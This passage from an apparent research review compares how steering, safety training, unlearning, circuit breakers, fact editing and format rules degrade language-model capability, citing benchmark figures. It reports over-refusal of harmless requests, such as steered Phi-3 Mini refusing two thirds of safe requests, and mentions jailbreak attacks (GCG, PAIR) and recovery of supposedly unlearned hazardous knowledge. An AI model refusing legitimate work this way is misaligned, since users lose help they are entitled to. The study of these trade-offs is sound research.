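Prompts had off-target effects too. Durmus and colleagues told the model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. Changing the prompt from general support for abortion rights to general opposition raised anti-abortion answers from 13% to 83% and anti-immigration answers from 16% to 51%, so the effect on immigration was half as large as the effect on abortion. This ratio was slightly lower for the anti-abortion feature, so by this rough measure the feature was no less specific than the prompt. People who hold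 one of these opinions often hold the other, and the model may have learned that link from their writing. That explanation is less convincing for gender and age bias.

The most promising result came from two features, one related to neutrality and one to presenting multiple perspectives. Turning up either feature tended to reduce bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. The neutrality feature may have lowered that accuracy slightly.

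The team acknowledged several limits. They tested a tiny fraction of the features, all on multiple-choice questions, and their accuracy estimates were noisy because they sampled only ten answers per question. They applied the steering to the user's question as well as the answer, so the model may have misinterpreted the question. They did not compare features with ordinary steering vectors, so the study cannot show which does less damage.

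### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

A month later, O'Brien and colleagues reported much larger losses in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, a small model with extensive safety training. They wanted the model to refuse dangerous requests more often. To find a feature that would do this, they recorded which ones were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each candidate at 12, tested it on 250 requests, and picked the one with the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals.

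They then compared two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard contains safe and unsafe requests, some disguised. The attack success rate comes from a separate test with multi-turn conversations.

| Intervention on Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | Safe WildGuard requests refused | Attack success rate | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
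| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At a setting of 12, the model refused nearly every unsafe request but also two thirds of the safe ones. It lost three quarters of its MMLU score above guessing and more than half of its GSM8K score. At 10, it kept most of the gain on unsafe requests and lost only about a quarter of its MMLU score above guessing. As with the refusal vector in Llama 2, the last increase in steering did the most damage. Going from 10 to 12 lowered the GSM8K score by another 34 points and raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests by only 5 points, although it also made the longer attacks less successful.

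The team found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, even on harmless subjects such as mathematics. The steered model became strongly biased toward answer C, so some of the MMLU loss may reflect that bias rather than missing knowledge. The bias cannot explain the loss on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number. Clamping a feature for philosophy could do even more damage, so the safety goal itself is not the cause either.

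The system prompt had almost no effect on exam scores, whereas clamping the feature lowered them. The prompted model also resisted the longer attacks slightly better than the model with the strongest clamp. But it refused more safe requests. On XSTest's safe requests that sound dangerous, it refused 55%, compared with 46% with the feature clamped at 12 and 22% without any intervention. The prompt was also much less effective than the feature against unsafe WildGuard requests.

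The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a refusal feature clamped at 2.5. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%, so the loss is not limited to Phi-3 Mini. The results list 60.65% as both the GSM8K score and the share of safe XSTest requests refused, so one of the two may be a copying error.

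Lower clamp values, which did less damage, worked well against one automated attack, GCG, but did little against another, PAIR. When the team clamped two refusal features in Phi-3 Mini at 4, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while MMLU lost 3 points and GSM8K gained 2. At 6, GCG succeeded only 3% of the time, but MMLU lost 7 points and GSM8K lost 1. PAIR still succeeded 87% of the time with the main refusal feature clamped at 4, compared with 91% without steering. Reducing that to 10% required a clamp of 12.

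Two choices may have made the results worse than necessary. The autoencoder was small, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger one might contain finer features that allow more precise steering. They also chose the feature for its effect on refusals, without looking for the one that did the least damage. A second refusal feature did less. It raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests to 79% and of safe ones to 19%, and GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.9%. MMLU accuracy still dropped to 57.5%, so this feature, too, lowered exam scores far more than the system prompt did.

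### Features against vectors and prompts

To compare the damage done by features and vectors, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested both on the same task in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. They tried to make each model mention one of ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess or yoga, while continuing an open-ended text. Another language model rated how coherent the texts were, and its ratings correlated well with those of human readers.

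Features and steering vectors both had to change the hidden state a lot before the topic appeared reliably, and both reduced coherence more than a prompt that asked for the topic. Steering towards yoga with a feature produced the sentence "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree". Stronger steering made the model repeat itself, as it did with every method that changed the hidden states.

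The best results apart from prompting came from the logit lens and a variant of it. The logit lens converts a hidden state in the middle of the model directly into scores for the next token, as if it were the final hidden state. Running the conversion backwards gives a direction that makes a chosen word more likely. With these two methods, the topic appeared in about half or more of the texts while coherence stayed close to normal. However, they suit single words, and most behaviours developers want to control can't be captured by one word.

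Bhalla and colleagues blame inaccurate labels for much of the features' poor performance. If a feature labelled "references to coffee" was really about beans, turning it up only sometimes produced mentions of coffee. Their method also put features at a disadvantage. They passed the autoencoder's approximation to the next layer without adding back the error, so the hidden state changed noticeably even before any steering. O'Brien's team added the error back, so this flaw can't explain the losses in Phi-3 Mini.

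Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a larger comparison on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts from the labels of autoencoder features at each of two layers per model and asked every method to work the concept into replies to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for how well it related to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

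$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33 out of 2. To treat each steering method fairly, the team tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

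The average score was 0.894 for prompting, 0.239 for steering vectors made from averages, and 0.165 for single features. A reply with no 0 in any category scores at least 1, so at most about one in six feature-steered replies and one in four vector-steered replies avoided a 0. Vectors also beat features on 59% of concepts, with ties counted as half. That lead is modest, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if single features were cleaner directions.

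AxBench does not directly measure loss of capability. A low score may mean that steering failed to introduce the concept or that it ruined the reply. But Wu and colleagues also found that replies became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased, and this was true of every method, including steering with features.

### Picking better features

Much of the debate since AxBench has been about whether it used the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that mainly detect something in the text from features that change what the model writes next, and reports that few do both. One feature in a small Gemma model was active on the word "primary", but turning it up had no effect until the model began repeating "school". Another feature, which promoted words about hair, had no such link to the input and steered the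 model smoothly.

They propose a quick test. The researcher turns up a feature while the model reads "In my experience," and checks whether the words most closely linked to that feature become more probable. The result is the feature's output score. On the larger Gemma model, steering only with high-scoring features gave much better AxBench results. The columns refer to the layer from which the concepts came:

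| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Vector made from averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features, original AxBench test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selected features clearly beat the averaged vectors and came close to light fine-tuning, but selection did not account for all of the gain. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues got most of it when they repeated the test with unselected features, presumably because they applied the steering differently. Selection also drops the concepts whose features score badly. In a wider sample of features, even a threshold ten times more lenient removed about 60%. The feature someone needs to control a particular behaviour may be among those removed.

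Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On several topics, steering worked about as well as light fine-tuning, but prompting still worked better. They consider feature steering "controlled damage", useful mainly for checking what a feature does, and advise against using it in products.

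Other experiments confirm that the damage varies a lot from feature to feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B at the same strength with each of three features that were prominent in a set of reasoning problems. On GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3% with one feature, 20.2% with another and 13.6% with the third. The last two scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. This was a small supplementary test, but it shows that strengthening a feature connected with reasoning does not necessarily improve reasoning.

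To test whether troublesome features can be predicted, Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how much it disturbed other features. Simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, partly predicted both. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that the method rated as clean disturbed others less, but their effects were no more consistent. The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each new one. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that similar geometry partly predicts how strongly a feature must be steered. A single safe range of strengths, like the one Anthropic found, could therefore be wide enough for one feature but too narrow for another to have any effect.

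Other studies changed the autoencoder or the way features are chosen. Most autoencoders allow only positive activations, so they need separate features for opposites such as male and female. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) also allowed negative activations, and its features matched or beat averaged vectors across a set of detection and steering tasks. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features whose activity while the model writes correlates with success on a task. It caused fewer unwanted changes than fine-tuning at comparable accuracy. Both results suggest that steering with features did poorly in 2024 partly because of the particular features and autoencoders researchers used.

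### Automatic steering on exam questions

Most of these comparisons rate short replies, so they don't show how much knowledge and reasoning a steered model loses. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared feature steering and prompting on MMLU, using Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples with and without that quality, finds the features that distinguish them and chooses a value for each, so it usually changes several features at once.

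The team made 14 such requests of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Under each request, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning before each answer. A language model rated the responses from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well they showed the requested style.

| Model and method | Requested style | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
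| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer had a stronger effect on style than prompting, but accuracy was 20 points lower than with prompting on the smaller model and 13 points lower on the larger one. Prompting preserved accuracy partly because it changed so little. It raised the larger model's style score by only 0.02, so these results don't show how much accuracy would drop with a prompt that substantially changed the style. On the smaller model, combining the two methods produced the strongest style and better accuracy than Auto Steer alone, but accuracy was still far below that of the unsteered model.

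The sample has only three questions per MMLU subject, 171 in all, so the accuracy for any one style request has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That is too imprecise to rank requests with similar scores, but it can't explain the worst results. When the team steered the 8B model to be educational and accessible, its accuracy fell to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. A request for humour lowered it to 32.2%, while a request to be concise left it at 60.8%. The team also counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer. This mostly happened when the response was incoherent, so some of the lost accuracy reflects garbled text rather than wrong conclusions.

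Many of the requested styles don't suit exam questions, such as humor or emotion in an answer about abstract algebra. Sprejer and colleagues reply that real products often need a style that the task doesn't naturally call for, such as empathy in a medical answer. The prompted models received the same requests and kept their accuracy, so the mismatch alone did not cause the damage. But it may have made steering look worse than it would on suitable tasks. The requests that reduced accuracy most were largely for styles that the models never used on exam questions without steering, so the tool had to change their behavior most. The models already used professional and analytical styles on their own.

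The team used only Auto Steer's default strength. They point out that a lower strength might have preserved more accuracy, and that the default may suit the larger model better than the smaller one. In Phi-3 Mini, lowering the clamp from 12 to 10 recovered 23 points on MMLU.

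## Do retraining, weight editing and format rules carry the same cost?

They do not, and the loss of capability varies as much within each method as between them. When Stickland's team lightly retrained Llama 2 to resist attacks, its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.1. Another team trained a reasoning model to refuse and cut its average test score almost in half. Changing one stored fact usually does little harm, but a long series of such edits can ruin a model. Researchers disagree about whether format rules, such as requiring an answer in a fixed structure, reduce capability at all when developers apply them well.

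### Preference training

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that training on human preferences lowered some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked such losses during training. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then trained it in rounds to be more helpful and harmless. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a second model scored the answers by how much people would like them, and the team retrained the first model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

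As the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose, reading comprehension and translation from French kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell. A developer who tested only common sense early in training would have concluded that the training made the model more capable.

The team tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising large weight changes and mixing in text from the original training. All of them reduced the loss, but they also gave up some of the gain in preference scores. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from averaging the weights before preference training, $\theta_0$, with the weights after it, $\theta$:

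$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - w)\,\theta_0 + w\,\theta$$

A larger $w$ keeps more of the preference training. Mixing in old text beat this method only on reading comprehension, even when the team used four times as much old text as preference data.

Lin and colleagues then chose a separate $w$ for each third of the layers and applied this version of the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model that others had already trained on preferences. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, but they suggest that some of the original loss of capability had brought no improvement in the model's answers. The team acknowledged that averaging reduces this loss without eliminating it.

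### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so safety training could reduce their abilities more than other models' if it disrupts that habit. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked solutions. Huang's team retrained it on 1,000 dangerous questions, going through the set five times, and compared two kinds of example answer. In DirectRefusal, every answer had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each answer had long reasoning about the question before the final answer.

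The harmful score below is the share of 1,000 new dangerous questions that the model answered harmfully. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a hard science exam, and MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful score | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
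| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at all three tests than before its reasoning training. On GPQA, where guessing scores 25%, the model lost more than two thirds of its margin over guessing. SafeChain did much less damage but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Its 10-point loss on AIME24 is weak evidence of damage, because the drop amounts to just three of 30 problems.

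DirectRefusal also lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points in two other reasoning models. SafeChain's effects on these models were less consistent. In DeepSeek32B, it lowered the GPQA score by 1 point and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang's team suggests that the drop in GPQA was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote. In LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

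Huang and colleagues showed that a crude method of safety training can greatly damage a model's reasoning. Their evidence is too narrow to support their broader conclusion that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The training set contained only dangerous questions, with no mathematics or other ordinary work to maintain the model's other abilities. The identical short reasoning in DirectRefusal may also have trained the model to reason less about everything. Later teams used less crude methods.

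### Removing the harmful part of each training step

Two of those later attempts try to filter each change to the weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the alignment tax as the fall in general benchmark scores after safety training. The method cannot adjust these scores directly during training, so it uses gradients, which are the directions in which a small change to the weights alters a training objective fastest.

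Imagine a model with two weights, and a safety objective that calls for changing them by (3, 4). If changing the first weight would affect answers to ordinary questions and changing the second would not, the developer can drop the first part and apply (0, 4). In a real model, the team computes gradients on small samples of ordinary data, a few hundred examples in all, and removes from the safety gradient $g$ everything that points in those directions:

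$$\tilde g = g - U(U^\top g)$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that together cover the ordinary gradients. The protection is approximate and holds only for small steps and for abilities that the samples represent, so the team recalculates $U$ every few steps.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B in two stages of safety training. In the first stage, the model imitated safe answers. The second used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In the results below, StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

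| Test (higher is better) | Before safety training | After | After, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 56.59 | 99.87 | 94.48 |
| WildChat | 15.80 | 59.40 | 45.80 |
| IFEval | 67.28 | 43.25 | 57.67 |
| AdvGLUE | 46.30 | 34.51 | 43.73 |
| MMLU | 71.07 | 69.00 | 70.00 |
| SimpleQA | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.28 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the model's score by 2 points on MMLU and 24 on IFEval. A paper that reported only MMLU would have shown little harm, although the model had become much worse at doing what users ask. Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points but reduced safety somewhat.

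The team's headline figure, the average percentage change across ten tests, makes the method look better than these scores do. It rises from 19.74% to 32.98% with projection, but SimpleQA's scores are so small that its percentage change goes from an 85% loss to a 73% gain. Excluding SimpleQA, the average is about 31% without projection and 29% with it. The individual scores are better evidence, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise, and they show that projection makes a useful trade of some safety for more capability. The trade was better on Qwen2.5-7B, where projection restored nearly all of the loss on IFEval and left the safety scores about the same, though MMLU fell by a further 1.5 points.

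Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied a similar idea to reasoning models. They trained on safety questions and reasoning problems together, and changed the safety gradient only when it would have made reasoning worse. They define the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning score, counting any rise as zero. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained a little capability on average.

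This is strong evidence that a trade-off as large as the one Huang's team found is avoidable. The projection explains only part of the result. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 on MATH500 instead of 93.1. That difference is much smaller than the one between Huang's two sets of examples. Including reasoning problems in safety training may matter more than the projection.

The average loss was small, but the model also had two larger ones. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. It also refused 22.3% of harmless requests across three tests, up from 4.7% before training. The refusal rate was 47.7% until the team added training on harmless requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. That is nearly true of the average reasoning score, but their definition of the tax leaves out refusals.

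*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an approach that freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning and applies safety training to the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies reduced the loss of capability, but a slight loss remained.

### Choosing the training data

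The choice of training examples can also change how much general capability a model loses. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on a public dataset of harmlessness preferences. They measured capability as the average score on five tests, including MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, and alignment as the share of new answer pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability.

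| Training data | Loss of capability | Gain in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5.42 points | 8.67 points |
| Random 5% | 1.08 points | 7.00 points |
| Selected 5% | 0.93 points | 10.82 points |

Using less data accounted for most of the reduction in capability loss. Careful selection reduced the loss by only another 0.15 points compared with a random sample, but it produced more alignment relative to the capability lost. The measure of alignment is indirect, however, since a model can rank two answers correctly and still write a bad one itself.

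The team chose pairs of answers that were similar in length, did not resemble general training data, and had similar probabilities under the original model. To check the last criterion, they sorted a preference dataset into five equal groups by the gap between the two probabilities and trained on each group separately. Training on the group with the smallest gaps lowered capability by 0.08 points, compared with 3.48 for the group with the largest. The model also learned less about human preferences from the large-gap group. Because the groups were the same size, the amount of data can't explain these differences.

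### Costs that common tests miss

A loss can also fall almost entirely on one task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on preferences about financial filings and repeated the training eight times. Most of the preferred answers were long analyses. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks with strict output formats. It lost 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing, 3.5 at writing a command for a software tool, and 30.2 at sorting questions into five categories, where the correct answer was a single short label. On the sorting task, the trained model broke the format in about 11% of cases, often by inventing a label, and chose the wrong category in about 26%. Yuan suggests that sorting suffered most because its short answers were the least like the long ones in training, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

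The same study nearly reported a loss that did not exist. Partway through training, measured accuracy on extraction fell to 62% because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan's scoring program treated the two as equal, accuracy was 99%.

The usual tests leave out some abilities, such as predicting how people will act. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models, which had only learned to continue text, with versions given further instruction or preference training. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base models predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games the result reversed, and the further-trained versions predicted better about four times as often. Shapira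 and colleagues argue that training on approval pushes a model towards how people think they should act, which is a poor guide once players bluff and retaliate. Most users would never notice this loss, but it matters to researchers who use models to simulate people.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may still have the knowledge to answer them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove that knowledge. They first wrote multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later study of knowledge removal, reports about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. After the removal, a model should do badly on these questions but as well as before on MMLU.

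Their removal method, RMU, retrains a few layers so that hazardous text leads to meaningless hidden states. It minimises

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state in the model under training and $h_0$ the one in the original. The first term pushes the hidden state for hazardous text $x_f$ towards $c\,u$, a random direction $u$ multiplied by a fixed number $c$. The second keeps the hidden state for ordinary text $x_r$ where it was, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

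Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 7.10. Other removal methods Li and colleagues tried damaged general capability far more and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

The loss was larger in subjects close to the material being removed. The model kept most of its college biology and computer science but did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. Li's team acknowledged that RMU removes too much, including introductory material that a student could safely learn. These losses barely change the overall score. If accuracy fell by 25 points in two of MMLU's 57 subjects and stayed the same in the rest, the average over subjects would fall by less than one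 point. A one-point loss on MMLU could therefore mean a trivial loss in every subject or a severe loss for anyone who works in virology.

The gain is also less secure than the scores suggest. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous capability from models treated with RMU, so much of the knowledge was probably hidden rather than removed.

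### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a related method that acts on the model's own harmful answers. They retrained models so that the hidden states that normally accompany harmful output point in a different direction. When a retrained model begins to write something dangerous, the text becomes incoherent. As in RMU, a second part of the training keeps the hidden states for ordinary conversations close to the original ones.

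Across a range of attacks, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate by about 87% in Mistral 7B and about 90% in Llama 3 8B. MT-Bench scores and the average score on standard exams fell by less than 1%. On these measures, circuit breakers offer one of the best trade-offs between safety and capability among the methods of 2024, far better than steering with a refusal vector or feature. The small loss depended on what the training preserved, because when Zou and colleagues stopped preserving the model's existing refusals, it resisted attacks better but lost capability.

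The method's main weakness is that it makes models refuse more harmless requests. Zou's team found only a modest rise in refusals in ordinary user conversations. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar tested the published models on harmless requests that sound dangerous and reported a large increase. Both results can be right, since few ordinary conversations contain requests that sound dangerous. The extra refusals affect a minority of users, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, and MT-Bench and standard exams include few questions of that kind.

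### Editing stored facts

Knowledge editing aims at a much smaller change, such as replacing the name of a company's chief executive. Several popular methods treat one weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A subject such as the company produces a list of numbers $k$, called a key, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the information the model has stored about that subject. To make the key return new information $v$, the simplest edit is

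$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, but the edit also affects any other key that overlaps with $k$. If the overlap, $k^\top k'/k^\top k$, is 0.1, a tenth of the change is also added to the information stored under $k'$. One such addition may do no harm. After 100 edits of the same size in unrelated directions, these unintended changes to other facts typically add up to about as much as one full edit. Methods used in practice choose the change more carefully to reduce the overlap with common keys, but they don't remove it.

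In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two Llama models, then tested the edited models on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. With the better methods, a single edit had little effect on performance. As the number of edits grew, performance fell on all the tasks, in some cases almost to zero. Most earlier studies could miss a general decline because they had checked only whether the model had learned the new fact and whether it had kept closely related ones.

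*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that even a single edit can make a model collapse. Few of the facts tested had this effect, but a developer who edits thousands of facts will probably encounter some that do.

Gu's team attributed the damage to edits that change the weights more than the new fact requires. An editing method searches for weights that make the new answer highly probable, with no penalty for changing other weights. The team's remedy, RECT, keeps the changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. This kept more than 94% of the editing performance and substantially reduced the damage to other tasks, which suggests that many of the discarded changes had contributed little to the new fact.

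### Requiring a fixed format

Software that uses a language model often needs the model's answers in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores information in labelled fields. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it while the model writes. To enforce it, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and the model picks from the rest. This leaves the weights and hidden states unchanged, but each forced token becomes part of the text that the model continues.

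In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that format rules made models worse at reasoning, and that stricter rules did more harm. They tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, on joining the last letters of several names, and on tracking shuffled objects. Strict formats sometimes helped on classification tasks, where the model only chooses a label.

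Part of the loss they found comes from the order of the output fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to help. Cobbe and colleagues had already shown that a model does far worse on GSM8K without written steps. A developer can remove this part of the loss by putting the reasoning field first.

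In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, published a rebuttal called *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the original study's comparison was uneven because the prompts for structured answers were worse than those for free text, and because a second language model had extracted the answers from free text. When Kurt repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with matched prompts, structured answers scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The differences are small and Kurt's employer has an interest in the result, but even equal scores would show that the format need not cause a large loss.

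Later tests mostly support this view, provided the format leaves room for reasoning. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) also found that enforcing a format slightly improved accuracy on such tasks. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) showed that a format with no room for reasoning does lower accuracy, and that letting the model reason freely before the rule takes effect recovers up to 10 percentage points. The dispute is therefore largely about what the rule covers. A format for the final answer lowers accuracy little or not at all, while one that prevents intermediate steps can lower it a lot on problems that need them.

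### Which costs are comparable?

MMLU scores before and after each intervention allow a rough comparison. RMU removed about 3% of Zephyr's margin over guessing, the two-stage safety training without projection removed about 4% of Llama 3.1 8B's, and clamping a refusal feature at 10 removed about a quarter of Phi-3 Mini's. Because the models differ, the gap between 3% and 4% is too small to interpret, but clamping probably did lower MMLU performance more than the other two methods. This ranking holds only for MMLU. The same safety training removed more than a third of Llama's score on IFEval.

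Alignment taxes from different papers are much harder to compare, because the papers start from different models. Shapira's team started from models with no instruction or preference training, while Lin's team started from one that already followed instructions. Huang's team started from a model whose reasoning training had more than tripled its rate of harmful answers, so there was more for safety training to repair. The tests also differ. A 10-point loss on 14,000 exam questions is stronger evidence than the same loss on a 30-problem competition, and neither test measures refusals of harmless requests.

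How much capability a model loses to editing depends on how many facts the developer changes. Two editing methods can be compared after the same number of edits to the same model, but there is no fair way to compare 100 corrected facts with one round of safety training. Format rules affect only the requests that use them, and the developer can drop them at any time, as with a prompt. Retraining, knowledge removal and editing change the weights, so the loss affects everyone who uses the model, including people who would never have asked for anything dangerous.

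## Why does changing one behaviour damage unrelated abilities?

The damage probably has several causes. Pushing a model towards one behaviour also shifts the probabilities of unrelated answers. Some of these shifts are systematic, because a model's concepts share directions in its hidden states. A strong push can also produce hidden states that the model never learned to handle. Most research on these causes concerns steering, because researchers can easily vary the size of the push and see how quickly the damage grows.

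### Steering as noise

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) tried to derive both the improvement in behaviour and the loss of capability from how a model chooses its next token. The model scores each possible token by how well the token's direction matches the final hidden state, and gives higher-scoring tokens a higher probability. Steering moves the final hidden state, so it raises some scores and lowers others.

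The team, which revised its theory in 2025, assumes that this movement raises the score of every good answer relative to every bad one on questions that involve the targeted behaviour. On unrelated questions, the team assumes that it changes the scores at random, without favouring the correct answer. The team also assumes that the final hidden state moves in proportion to the steering strength, which its measurements support as long as the strength is not too large.

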